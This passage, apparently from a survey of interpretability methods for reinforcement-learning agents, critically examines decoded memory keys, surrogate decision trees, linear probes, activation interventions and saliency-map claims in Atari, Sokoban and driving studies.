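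This is what the hypothesis predicts, but the frame is a single example and could never occur in the game. It also keeps much of what surrounded Ms. Pac-Man in each of the four originals, including bright pellets, so the network might be responding to her position together with what is immediately around her.

### The agreement score

Annasamy and Sycara also tried to measure how well the decoded images explain the agent's choices. Their agreement score replaces the network's comparison of embeddings with a comparison of pictures:

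- They decode all the keys, which gives 20 images for each of the nine actions in Ms. Pac-Man.
- For the current frame, they compute its cosine similarity to each image. This is the dot product of the two pictures divided by the product of their lengths.
- For each action, a softmax turns the 20 similarities into weights, and the weighted average of the 20 returns gives a substitute Q-value.
- They add the same small uncertainty bonus as in training and select the action with the highest total.

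The score is the percentage of steps on which this action matches the one the agent takes, averaged over five runs. The researchers computed it for four kinds of decoder. The simplest comes from a plain autoencoder, which learns only to rebuild its input. A variational autoencoder also adds noise to the embeddings during training, and a setting β controls a penalty that pulls them towards a standard distribution.

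| Decoder | Colour frames | Grey, rescaled frames |
|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | 30.76% | 19.87% |
| Variational, β = 0 | 29.78% | 18.14% |
| Variational, β = 0.01 | 16.8% | 10.97% |
| Deeper variational, β = 0 | 23.73% | 14.56% |

Raising β is supposed to make each number in an embedding represent a separate feature of the scene. Here it removed almost all the objects from the images, and agreement fell too. But clearer images did not always predict the agent's actions better. The variational decoder with β = 0 gave sharper pictures than the plain one, and the deeper version gave slightly clearer ghosts, yet both had lower agreement scores. Someone choosing a decoder by eye would therefore have picked a less predictive one. However, the reconstruction loss is part of the agent's training, so if each decoder was trained with its own agent, differences between the agents may also have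 affected the scores.

Annasamy and Sycara compare these figures with about 11%, the score for picking one of nine actions at random. That baseline is too low, because they also report that three actions (right, down-left and up-left) made up nearly 65% of the agent's choices. The most common action must therefore account for at least about 22%, and always guessing it would score that much without using the screen. If the agents chose actions with similar frequencies, this rule would beat every score on grey frames, and the deeper decoder's 23.73% on colour frames would be barely above the rule's minimum. The rule could score much more. If the three shares were 35%, 20% and 10%, for example, it would beat all four decoders.

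The images therefore predict the agent's actions poorly under this score, but the score would produce low agreement even if the images were accurate, so the result does not refute the memorisation hypothesis. Pixel values are never negative, so every cosine similarity lies between 0 and 1, and a softmax over such numbers is nearly flat. Even if one image matched the frame perfectly and the other 19 had nothing in common with it, the matching image would get only 12.5% of the weight. The frames in Ms. Pac-Man all share the same maze, so real similarities must be much closer together than in this example. The network's own attention does not have this limit, because training can make the dot products between embeddings and keys arbitrarily large.

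When the softmax is flat, many poorly matching images can together outweigh one good match. Suppose the 20 returns are evenly spaced from −25 to 25. For "right", the image for 25 has a similarity of 0.9 to the frame and the other 19 images have 0.8. The good match gets 5.5% of the weight and the others get 5.0% each, so the substitute Q-value is 0.13. For "left", no image matches well. The ten images for positive returns have a similarity of 0.83 and the ten for negative returns have 0.77, so the substitute Q-value is 0.39. The predicted action is therefore left, although the best match by far is the image for moving right with a return of 25.

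Cosine similarity also compares whole frames, but the hypothesis is about the position of one small character. Two frames with Ms. Pac-Man in the same place may score as less similar than two with her in neighbouring corridors, because the remaining pellets differ. A fairer score would locate her in the frame, find the blob nearest to her and use only the image that contains it. At the very least, the softmax needs a scaling factor that makes its weights as peaked as the network's own.

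Annasamy and Sycara suggest that agreement of 80% to 90% would have indicated memorisation. Even that would have been ambiguous, because they measured agreement during normal play. An agent that had memorised positions and one that had learned what pellets do could behave identically there, and accurate images of the situations in which each action leads to reward would predict both agents' actions.

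### Keys the decoder never saw

The researchers attribute the low scores to the decoder's training, which never included keys. The decoder learned to rebuild frames from the embeddings of real states, but a key is a free vector that the network adjusts to make its Q-values accurate. The decoder's output for a key is therefore an extrapolation unless the key lies close to real embeddings.

Annasamy and Sycara argue that the keys lie within the range of real state embeddings, because they appear among those embeddings on a t-SNE map. But Bergam and colleagues proved that t-SNE can't show a point as extremely far from all the others, and in their experiments distant outliers often ended up inside the main clusters. Keys far outside the range of real embeddings could therefore also appear among them on the map. Measuring the distance from each key to the nearest embedding in the original 256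 dimensions, and comparing it with the usual distance between neighbouring states, would show whether the keys are within range.

Two other observations suggest that the decoder handles keys less well than states. Annasamy and Sycara moved in small steps from a key to the embedding of a real frame, decoding each point on the way. They could reconstruct most of the path, but the shapes and colours of objects were not always clear at the key itself. They also found that images for frequent combinations of action and return had less noise, perhaps because frequent use brings a key closer to real embeddings, or because the decoder was trained on more states near that key.

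A poor image may therefore result from a poor decoder. A convincing image can also mislead, because a decoder that has learned what Ms. Pac-Man looks like can draw her from a vector that encodes nothing about her. One check is to feed the decoded image back into the network and see whether the key it came from receives most of the attention. If a different key does, the image doesn't show what the original key responds to. Another check, which avoids the decoder, is to collect the real frames for which the network puts the most weight on a key and see whether they have anything in common besides Ms. Pac-Man's position.

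### Replacing the policy with a simpler one

Another way to explain a whole policy is to train a surrogate, a simple model that imitates the agent's choices, and examine the surrogate. A decision tree, for example, reaches an action through a series of yes-or-no questions about the state. Unlike a decoded key, it gives a definite prediction for every state, so it is easy to test. But the agent may reach the same actions in a completely different way.

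In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) built surrogates for agents that play two Atari games (Ms. Pac-Man and Road Runner) and LunarLander, a simulation in which a craft must land softly. They recorded every state and action from 1,000 games per agent. For the Atari games, a convolutional network reduced each state to 16 numbers. They fitted a decision tree, a linear regression and a logistic regression to all the recorded state-action pairs. They then computed Shapley values, which give each feature a share of the credit for a decision based on how much the output changes when that feature is added to different subsets of the others.

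In Ms. Pac-Man, the tree scored almost the same as the DQN it imitated, and logistic regression reached 87.1% of the DQN's return. The trees are still hard to learn from because their 16 features have no known meaning. A typical split tests whether feature 13 is at most 0.81. The printed trees also stop after three levels for readability, so they differ from the full trees that produced the reported results.

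Researchers usually judge a surrogate by its fidelity, the share of states in which it chooses the same action as the agent, but a surrogate with high fidelity can still earn a very different return. For the DQN in LunarLander, the tree agreed with the agent in 78.0% of states and the logistic regression in 73.0%, but the tree earned 45.6% of the agent's return and the logistic regression 198.4%. Qian and colleagues therefore treat return as the main measure and fidelity as secondary. That makes sense for replacing the agent but less so for understanding it, because a surrogate that earns almost twice the agent's return is clearly doing something the agent does not do.

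An earlier version of the method showed the same mismatch. Qian and Zhao (2026), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, fitted their surrogates to a few states on the borders between actions. They grouped the recorded states by their Shapley values into one cluster per action, found one state midway between each pair of clusters, and labeled it with the action the agent chose there. The original SILVER method had inferred these labels from the clusters alone, which becomes ambiguous when there are more than two actions. Ms. Pac-Man has nine actions, which form 36 pairs, so each surrogate for that game was fitted to only 36 states. One logistic regression matched its agent in 82.9% of states but played badly, while a tree for Road Runner matched its agent in only 54.7% of states but scored higher than the agent.

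Like the agreement score, fidelity needs a baseline. One of the Ms. Pac-Man agents in *ReShap* took the same action in all 173,506 recorded states, so a tree with a single leaf imitated it perfectly. Qian and colleagues rightly call this result uninformative. Less extreme cases are easier to overlook. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026), a tree agrees with its agent in 78.3% of test states, but one of its leaves covers 89.6% of the samples and always gives the same action. If that leaf covers the same share of the test states, the other leaves contribute at most 10.4 percentage points of the agreement, so always giving that one action would score at least 67.9%.

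### Fidelity outside the visited states

A fidelity score averages over the states in a dataset, so states missing from the dataset don't affect it. Suppose that whenever a Ms. Pac-Man agent reaches a certain junction, a ghost is approaching from the left, and the agent always turns right. One tree has the rule "at this junction, turn right" and another has "if a ghost is approaching from the left, turn right". Both have perfect fidelity at the junction, but the first explains the turn as memorised position and the second as ghost avoidance. The trees may disagree if someone moves the ghost.

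Holding out some of the data doesn't solve this. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) follows the usual practice and measures fidelity on 20,000 held-out state-action pairs. This can reveal whether a tree has fitted noise, a real risk with about 1,800 leaves. But if the held-out pairs come from the same kind of play as the training pairs, the ghost will also approach from the left in them.

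When the surrogate controls the game, a small error may also lead to a state the agent never visited, where the surrogate has no example to follow and is likely to make more errors. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026), a tree closely matched a neural network's actions when both received the same recorded states. When the tree had to balance a pole by itself, it kept the pole from falling, but unlike the network, it switched rapidly between strong pushes and the pole swung back and forth between two angles.

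One remedy is DAgger, an imitation method used in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025). DAgger lets the surrogate play, has the agent label the states the surrogate reaches, adds these to the training data and fits the surrogate again. This covers some off-policy states, but only those that the surrogate's mistakes lead to. It would not produce, for example, a board with a ghost moved to the other side of the junction.

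*Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (2026) uses the agent's own value estimates to measure how much worse the surrogate's actions are than the agent's. This distinguishes harmless disagreements from disastrous ones, which simple fidelity weights equally. However, the value estimates come from the same training as the policy, so they may also be wrong in unfamiliar states.

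*ORCAID* (2026) took rules from a surrogate, mirrored them to cover symmetrical situations, and overrode the agent's decisions with them. If the agent then does better, it had failed to apply on one side what it had learned on the other. This finds weaknesses in the policy, but it doesn't test whether the surrogate describes the policy correctly in the mirrored situations. That test would be easy to add, since the trained network outputs an action for any state. A researcher could mirror the state, compare the agent's action with the surrogate's, and report fidelity separately for states that the agent never visited.

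## Probing hidden layers and changing what they encode

A probe is a small classifier that takes the activations of one hidden layer in an agent's network and tries to predict a fact the researcher has chosen, such as where a ghost is or which way the agent will push a box. It tests what the network encodes about the game, which a decision tree can fail to reveal even when it imitates the agent's actions.

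### Training and checking a probe

The procedure has four steps:

- Let the trained agent play many episodes, and label every state with the fact in question.
- Record the activations g of the chosen layer in each state.
- Keep the agent's weights fixed and train a linear classifier on the activations. It gives each possible answer k a score w_k · g + b_k, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities.
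- Measure how well the classifier predicts the labels in other episodes.

A probe's success means different things at different layers. In a DQN, the Q-values are a linear function of the embedding, so the output layer could use any information that a linear probe can decode from the embedding. Information that a probe can decode only from the first convolutional layer may be lost before it reaches the output.

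Researchers usually keep probes linear because a large nonlinear probe could compute the ball's position from raw pixels, so its success would be little evidence of what the agent encodes. But a linear probe can fail even when the network does encode the position, if only a nonlinear function can read it.

Frames from one episode must all go into the training set or all into the test set. Neighbouring frames are almost identical, so if frame 100 is in the training set and frame 101 is in the test set, the probe can score well by matching one to the other. In Ms. Pac-Man, the pattern of remaining pellets also identifies the episode and the moment, so a probe could look up where the ghosts were at that moment without reading any general code for their position. Removing exact duplicates doesn't prevent this. The problem is worse for facts about the future, because neighbouring frames share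 the same future. Even splitting by episode tests the probe only on more play by the same policy, not on out-of-sample states, and the same limit applies to tests of a surrogate's fidelity.

Accuracy can be misleading when one answer is much more common than the others. Suppose a probe has to detect whether a ghost is close to Ms. Pac-Man, and no ghost is close in 880 of 1,000 test frames. The probe correctly answers no in 860 of those frames and yes in 40 of the other 120, so its accuracy is 90%. But always answering no would give 88%, and the probe misses two-thirds of the frames in which a ghost is close.

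The failure shows up in the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the probe's yes answers that are right) and recall (the share of true cases it finds). Here precision is 40/60 and recall is 40/120, so F1 for yes is 0.44. Macro F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each answer, is 0.69 for the probe and 0.47 for always answering no. To find out how much of the 0.69 comes from training the agent, a researcher can train the same probe on the raw input and on a network with random weights.

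### Probes of Atari networks

*Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari* (Anand, Racah and colleagues, 2019) made this kind of test practical for Atari games. The games keep object positions, scores and lives in the console's 128 bytes of working memory, and the researchers used annotated copies of the games' code to find which byte holds which fact. Their software automatically labels every frame in 22 games, with 17 facts for Ms. Pac-Man and 35 for Breakout. Most of Breakout's describe the bricks.

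Their main aim was to compare ways of training an image network without rewards. Each network condensed the frame into 256 numbers, and each probe had to pick the exact value of one byte out of 256 possibilities. Such a probe has more than 65,000 weights, so it is large even though it is linear. They trained it on 35,000 frames and tested it on 10,000. On frames from random play, the mean F1 scores were as follows:

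| Network | All facts | Positions of small objects | Score, clock, lives and displays |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (most common value) | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Untrained, random weights | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.58 |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.54 |
| Anand and colleagues' method | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.87 |
| Trained on the labels themselves | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.91 |

Anand and colleagues train the network to match patches of one frame with the next frame. The autoencoder did no better than a network with random weights. They think this is because leaving out a ball or a missile barely increases the autoencoder's loss, as with the interpretable DQN's reconstruction loss.

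In an appendix, they also probed agents that PPO had trained for 50 million frames. The probes' mean F1 was 0.27, against 0.38 for an untrained network on the same frames, so training had apparently made the facts harder to decode.

| Game | Agent's score | Most common value | Untrained network | Trained agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Breakout | 580 | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
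| Ms. Pac-Man | 4,588 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| Seaquest | 1,620 | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 0.08 | 0.68 | 0.07 |
| Tennis | −4.3 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.66 |

The agent never scored in Montezuma's Revenge, so training did little to make it encode anything. The Pong result is more surprising, because the agent won every point and must have responded to the ball somehow. But it may not need the ball's exact coordinates. To choose between up and down, it only needs to know whether the ball will arrive above or below the paddle, and a network that kept only this would fail a test on 256 exact values. Anand and colleagues call these results preliminary.

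Later researchers have used the labels to compare methods of training image networks. Meng et al. (2023), in *Unsupervised Representation Learning in Partially Observable Atari Games*, applied the same probing protocol to 20 games with parts of the screen masked. Such comparisons measure how much information about the game a network retains, not how an agent chooses its actions.

### Information that the policy does not use

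The main weakness of probes is that they can show that a layer contains information, but not that later layers use it. A probe can often read the score and the number of lives even from an untrained network, which has no policy worth explaining, because random filters preserve much of the image.

Suppose a DQN has an embedding of two numbers. The first, h₁, is 1 when a ghost is near and 0 otherwise. The second, h₂, is 1 when the nearest pellets are on the left and −1 when they are on the right. If the output layer computes

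Q(left) = 5 + h₂ and Q(right) = 5 − h₂,

a probe can detect ghosts perfectly from h₁, but the agent ignores them. If the output layer instead subtracts 3h₁ from both Q-values, a ghost lowers the forecast and still has no effect on the choice of action.

Researchers can tell these cases apart by intervening on the activations. The researcher changes h₁ from 0 to 1, leaves everything else alone, runs the rest of the network and checks whether the action changes. If the agent uses h₁ to avoid ghosts, it should now act as if a ghost were near.

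### Planning concepts in a Sokoban agent

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, combined probes with interventions of this kind. They studied Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 board. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable.

Their agent is an actor-critic with three convolutional LSTM layers. It runs these layers three times before each move, and each run is called a tick. Every layer stores 32 numbers for each square of the board. The agent sees a symbolic description of the squares instead of pixels, which makes its task easier in this respect than an Atari agent's. It trained for 250 million steps on 900,000 levels and solved 97.3% of unseen ones. It has no built-in model of the game's rules or search procedure, but agents of this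 design solve more levels when forced to wait before their first move, as if they used the time to plan.

Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms possible sequences of future actions, evaluates their predicted consequences and lets the result guide what it does. They guessed that a planning agent would encode two facts about each square:

- the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, or "never" if it won't
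- the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it, or "never".

These labels depend on what the agent does later, so the researchers could assign them only after each episode ended. They trained probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 episodes from separate levels. The smallest probes used the 32 activations at the square being classified and had 160 weights. Larger probes also used the activations at the eight surrounding squares. Baseline probes received the contents of the same squares on the board instead of the agent's activations. The table gives macro F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for each answer.

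| Input to the probe | Agent's steps, one square | Agent's steps, 3 by 3 | Box pushes, one square | Box pushes, 3 by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Layer 2 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Layer 3 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Board itself | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.52 |

Macro F1 is the right measure here because most squares are labelled "never". Judging by the baseline's precision and recall, about nine in ten squares have that label for box pushes, so always answering "never" would be about 90% accurate.

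The one-square baseline is easy to beat, since a single square shows little more than whether it contains a wall, a box or a target. The 3 by 3 baseline is fairer, and the gap remains large. Bush and colleagues also probed the agent at intervals during the first 50 million steps of training. The probe scores rose over the same period that the agent began to benefit from waiting, so the network's architecture alone doesn't explain them.

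Bush and colleagues also tested a rival hypothesis, that the agent stores its plan as a list of moves. They used probes with access to a whole layer to predict the action one to ten steps ahead, and these did only slightly better than probes of the board. They consider the hypothesis refuted, but the result rules out only a list that a linear probe can read.

Applying the probes to every square gives a map of arrows that usually connect boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps, the arrows predicted its later moves more accurately from one tick to the next. In some levels, a route first passed through a corridor that the agent could not use, then changed to a longer route that worked. Bush and colleagues write that the agent "realizes" a route is infeasible, but they observed only that the arrows changed. Routes grew forward from boxes and backward from targets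 at the same time.

They found behavioural support in levels where an obvious first push blocks a corridor with another box at its end. To solve at least half the levels at each of four corridor lengths, the agent needed zero, one, two and three steps of waiting, from the shortest corridors to the longest. A search that works backwards from the far end of the corridor would also take longer as the corridor's length increased.

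### Changing the agent's plan

To test whether the agent uses these arrows, Bush and colleagues added the probe's own weight vector to the activations at a square:

g′ = g + w_k.

This raises the probe's score for answer k there. If the agent relies on the same encoding, it should now act as if k were part of its plan.

They designed levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the vector for "never" to every square of the short route, and a direction vector at the start of the long route. An intervention succeeded only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The routes were for the agent in 200 levels and for a box in another 200. As a control, the researchers added random vectors of similar length. The table shows success rates in per cent.

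| Layer changed | Agent's route, probe vectors | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The control matters because there are only two sensible routes, so anything that disrupts the short one may send the agent along the other. Random vectors did this in about a quarter of cases on average. For the agent's route in the third layer, their success rate had a standard deviation of 37.9 points across five sets of vectors, so at least one set must have worked in well over half the levels. The probe vectors worked much more often and far more consistently, but using a single set of random vectors as the control could have been seriously misleading.

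Making the vectors too long lowered the success rate, probably because it pushed the activations outside the range the network normally produces. Changing activations can therefore give later layers unfamiliar inputs, as blurring part of a frame can.

Bush and colleagues also built 200 levels with blockable corridors, none of which the agent could solve without waiting. Adding a vector for stepping into the corridor, or for pushing the nearby box out of the way, let the agent solve levels it otherwise failed. This result is harder to explain as disruption, because damaging a network rarely makes it solve harder puzzles. But the effect depended on the layer. In the second layer, the vector for the agent's step worked well, while the vector for the box worked no better than a random one.

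### Levels unlike the training levels

The probes were trained on ordinary levels, but these intervention levels were all handmade. The vectors therefore still represented the same concepts on boards with unusual layouts, which is the study's best out-of-sample evidence.

Bush and colleagues also decoded plans in four kinds of level that differ more from the training levels, with five examples of each. When they removed the agent from the board, the arrows still connected boxes to targets, although in some levels the plan later disappeared for reasons they can't explain. With five or six boxes instead of four, the plans included the extra ones. When a new wall blocked a planned route, the arrows moved to another route. When a wall vanished and opened a shorter route, the arrows changed in three examples but not in two.

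These examples show what can happen but not how often it does. They also test the agent and the probe together, so wrong arrows on a strange board could mean that the agent planned badly or that the probe no longer decodes the plan correctly. Comparing the arrows with the agent's later moves would distinguish these cases. In the levels where the arrows still showed the old route after a wall vanished, the explanation would be right if the agent then pushed the box along that route, even though a better one was available.

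### Reading the plan from single channels

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied a separately trained network of the same design, which plays on 10-by-10 boards from colour images. Each of its three layers stores 32 numbers per square, one for each channel. The researchers inspected all 96 channels without using probes and found that 59 carry parts of the plan. For example, a high value in a "box right" channel means that the agent will push a box right from that square.

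To check these labels, they erased what a group of channels had stored from earlier steps but let the network recompute the channels' values from the current observation. Doing this to the 59 path channels reduced the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Doing it to a random 37 of the path channels still reduced the solve rate by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference.

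They also changed activations to make the agent take a different action from the one it had chosen. Setting the box channels worked in 86.3% of cases, compared with 82.5% for vectors from a probe for box movements. For the agent's own movements, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. Channels that hold the next action reached 99.7%, but they feed almost directly into the output, so changing them provides little evidence about planning.

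Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that probes find "a predictive, not causal representation", because they also put weight on channels that are only correlated with the plan. Suppose one channel drives the agent's pushes and a second rises and falls with it but has no effect. A probe may weight them equally, since both predict the push. Moving the activations one unit along the probe's vector then changes the channel that matters by only 0.71. If the two channels stop varying together on an unfamiliar board, the probe will also predict the plan incorrectly. The criticism is well supported for the agent's movements but less well supported for box movements, where the gap of about four points is small compared with the reported uncertainty of more than two points on each figure.

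Once the researchers knew the channels, they could examine the weights between them. Some convolutional filters extend a route by one square, forward from a box or backward from a target. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which the same filters carry back along the route, erasing it. Where two routes for a box compete, the stronger one suppresses the other. When the researchers removed the connections responsible for this suppression, both routes stayed active in a level where they were equally good. They found the same types of filter in four other trained networks.

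This account also predicts behavior in new situations. If the network builds routes by repeated extension, it should choose a short route only because that route connects first, not because it stores the length. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes. They also reasoned that long routes fade on large boards because the filters are too weak to sustain them. Multiplying those filters by 1.4 let the agent solve a level of 40 by 40 squares, sixteen times the area of its training boards. This result is from a single level, but they used the explanation to choose which weights to change.

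Sokoban suits this approach unusually well because the network keeps a separate set of activations for each square, and a plan consists of moves between neighbouring squares. A standard DQN's embedding has no such layout. Bush and colleagues report some evidence of planning in other networks and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

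### Probes of driving policies

Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, applied the same combination of probes and interventions to simulated driving. One policy learned through PPO, and others learned by imitating recorded traffic. The probes predicted where on an 8-by-8 grid the policy's own car and a nearby vehicle would be one to four seconds later. From the probes' scores, the researchers subtracted the score of a probe trained on the raw input.

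The PPO policy covered 99% of the distance to its goals on average. Probes predicted other vehicles better from its hidden layers than from the raw input. This advantage shrank as the policy trained on more scenes and came to emphasise its own route. Across the policies, correct predictions of the vehicle that mattered often came too late in near-collisions. An average probe score can hide this, because most traffic scenes are uneventful and the car's safety depends on rare moments.

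Jeon and colleagues then changed the activations to correct mistaken predictions, and the decoded route of the policy's own car became safer. This is weaker evidence than the Sokoban results because another probe measured the outcome, and a change in the decoded route doesn't guarantee that the car would steer differently.

In all these studies, the researchers had to guess in advance which facts the network encodes. Sparse autoencoders reduce the need to guess. They learn a large set of features from the activations and rebuild each activation vector from only a few of them. The researcher then works out what each feature stands for. Jeon and colleagues cite a 2025 work by Tas and Wagner that used sparse autoencoders to interpret and control the motion of a simulated car. The features still need the same test as a probe's vector, since an easily recognised feature may have no effect on what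 the agent does.

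## Testing an explanation by changing the game

Changing a network's activations can show which internal signals affect its actions, but the researcher first has to find those signals. Changing the game doesn't require this. The researcher moves a ghost or shifts a wall, the game draws the new screen as usual, and the agent responds. The researcher can then check the response against any explanation that predicts it, whichever method produced the explanation.

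### Correct explanations of failing agents

This kind of experiment shows whether the agent did what the explanation predicted and whether it still played well. These two results are easy to confuse. The table gives an invented example of each combination.

| | Agent still plays well | Agent plays badly |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction right | Claim: it ignores the displayed score. The display changes and the agent moves as before. | Claim: it has memorised a route. A ghost now blocks the route and the agent runs into it. |
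| Prediction wrong | Claim: it has memorised a route. The agent leaves the route and avoids the ghost. | Claim: it avoids ghosts. The agent runs into a ghost in an unfamiliar corridor. |

The score shows only how to categorise a result. The claim that an agent has memorised its route is supported when the agent fails in the way the claim predicts, and weakened when the agent recovers.

A low score alone does not confirm memorisation. Suppose the agent loses 90 of 100 games in which a ghost blocks its old route. The memorisation claim predicted its behaviour if the agent followed that route into the ghost in 85 of the losses, but was wrong if the agent stopped or wandered about in 85 of them, even though the score might be the same.

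The change must also lead rival explanations to predict different actions. A small change to the screen leaves most agents' behavior much the same, so almost any explanation that predicts this will look accurate.

### Forty-six claims, three of them tested

Atrey and colleagues examined 90 papers to see how researchers used saliency maps to explain game-playing agents. Eleven of the papers made claims based on the maps, 46 in total. All 46 claims treated bright areas as what the agent was focusing on, and 40 went on to explain the agent's behaviour. Only three came with further experimental evidence.

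| Type of map | Claims with further evidence | Claims that explain behaviour | All claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Perturbation | 1 | 9 | 11 |
| Attention | 0 | 8 | 9 |
| Gradient | 0 | 19 | 21 |

The claims are not an even sample of the field, because 17 come from one 2018 paper by Yang and colleagues. The survey also covers only work up to 2019. But so few of the claims were tested (7%) that neither problem changes the conclusion about that period.

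Rupprecht and colleagues tested their claim that a Seaquest agent had not learned to surface when its oxygen ran low. They let the agent play several more games and found that it died mostly from suffocation, not from collisions. The explanation was right, although the evidence came from ordinary play and not from a changed game.

Annasamy and Sycara made the other two tested claims, which they tested by adding a pellet in Ms. Pac-Man and inverting the alien formation in Space Invaders. Atrey and colleagues list both claims under object saliency, but Annasamy and Sycara suspected memorisation in Ms. Pac-Man largely because of images decoded from memory keys. Researchers may therefore have tested even fewer than 7% of the claims they drew from saliency maps.

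Some of the untested claims could not be tested as worded. Zahavy and colleagues wrote that a Seaquest agent noticed a diver but misunderstood it as an enemy, and Atrey and colleagues asked what observation could show that an agent had not misunderstood something. Part of the claim can be tested if it is restated in terms of behaviour. If the agent treats divers as enemies, it should shoot at a diver about as often as at an enemy in the same position.

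Yang and colleagues wrote that their agent in the racing game Enduro "celebrates in advance", because its saliency moved from the cars to the counter showing how many were left to overtake. A testable version of this claim is that the agent will steer differently if an experimenter lowers the counter early.

### From a salient object to a prediction

Atrey and colleagues recommend stating every claim in the same form:

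{concept set X} is salient ⟹ the agent has learned {representation R}, resulting in {behaviour B}.

For a Breakout agent whose saliency map is bright around a gap in the wall, the claim is that bricks are salient (X), so the agent has learned to identify a partly complete tunnel (R), and it therefore moves the paddle to hit the ball towards that gap (B). X is what the map shows, R is what the researcher infers about the network, and B is what anyone can observe in the game. Each part can be wrong while the others are right. For example, the bricks may be salient and the ball may often go through the gap without the network representing tunnels at all.

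To test a claim, an experimenter has to change something. Atrey and colleagues distinguish three kinds of change by what they affect:

- A distortion changes the pixels but leaves both the game state and the concepts alone. Blurring a patch or adding noise to the screen usually does this.
- A semantics-preserving intervention changes the pixels and the game state but leaves the concept under test intact. An example is mirroring a board that has a line of symmetry.
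- A fat-hand intervention changes the game state and also alters the concept by accident. An example is moving the player to a new position, which also changes its distance from every enemy.

The same change to a game can preserve the concept in one explanation and alter it in another. For example, mirroring a Breakout screen preserves "a tunnel through the wall" but not "a tunnel on the left". An experimenter therefore has to specify the concept before choosing the change.

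Atrey and colleagues tested explanations drawn from saliency maps by changing the game state, whereas most saliency methods distort the agent's input. They used Toybox, a set of reimplemented Atari games in which an experimenter can set the position of every object. They trained A2C agents with the standard three-layer network on Breakout and Amidar, looked for striking patterns in the saliency maps, and turned three of the patterns into claims. They tested each claim with gradient, perturbation and object saliency.

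The method suits agents without memory. Atrey and colleagues warn that repeated interventions would not work well on a recurrent agent, because its memory of one altered game state could affect its response to the next.

### Moving the tunnel in Breakout

If the Breakout agent identifies tunnels in general, as claimed, the saliency around the gap should stay about the same when the whole brick pattern moves sideways. Instead, the gap became less salient when the bricks moved left and more salient when they moved right. Because the paddle was on the right, the researchers also moved the ball and paddle to the far left along with the bricks. The saliency still did not follow the tunnel, and mirroring the scene did not produce a mirrored saliency map.

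Moving the ball and paddle was necessary because shifting the bricks alone also changes the ball's distance from the gap. For an agent that aims only at gaps within reach, that would be a fat-hand intervention. Mirroring has to include all four frames that the network sees at once, or the ball will seem to jump across the screen.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that location confounds the link between the tunnel and the saliency, or at least that the link depends heavily on location. The original map was made with the tunnel in only one location, so a reader could not tell from it whether the tunnel or its location mattered.

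This counts against the claim that the agent aims at tunnels in general, but it does not show that the saliency map was wrong. The researchers reason that a learned policy should respond in the same way to states with the same meaning, but nothing in training guarantees this. The agent may have learned to send the ball towards one familiar gap, without any concept that would apply to a gap elsewhere. If so, its computation would differ after the shift and a faithful map should change too, so the mistake would lie in how people interpreted the first map.

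Alternatively, the agent may aim at the tunnel wherever it is, and the saliency method fails to show this. If so, the ball should go towards the new gap about as often as it went towards the old one. If the agent never had the concept, its shots should not follow the gap. Atrey and colleagues measured only saliency in this experiment, so they tested the link between the tunnel and the map but not the agent's behaviour, which is the last part of their own template.

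### Changing the displayed score in Amidar

In Amidar, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's character. Since the game is deterministic, the agent could infer from the score how far it had got in a familiar sequence of moves. Atrey and colleagues claimed that the agent uses the score as a guide to the board and therefore takes similar paths from game to game.

They changed the displayed score in four ways and compared the first 1,000 steps with normal play, averaging over 50 samples. The table gives the correlation between the change in reward and the change in the score's object saliency.

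| Change to the displayed score | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 | below 0.001 |
| Replaced by a random number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 | below 0.001 |
| Fixed at one value from 0 to 200 for the whole game | 0.041 | 0.20 |
| Started at 3,000 and lowered by 1 to 20 at every step | 0.119 | below 0.001 |

All four changes reduced the agent's reward to some degree, typically because it died early, but the saliency of the score stayed close to its normal course. The researchers conclude that saliency does not determine behaviour, since very different results came with nearly the same saliency.

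The researchers write that only one of the correlations is statistically significant, but their table shows three. Even so, the correlations give the saliency map little support, because the largest accounts for less than 8% of the variation. Their significance also means little, since successive steps of a game are not independent measurements. The researchers also set saliency to zero after an agent died and froze its reward at the last value. An early death could therefore push both measures below normal at the same time and create some correlation on its own.

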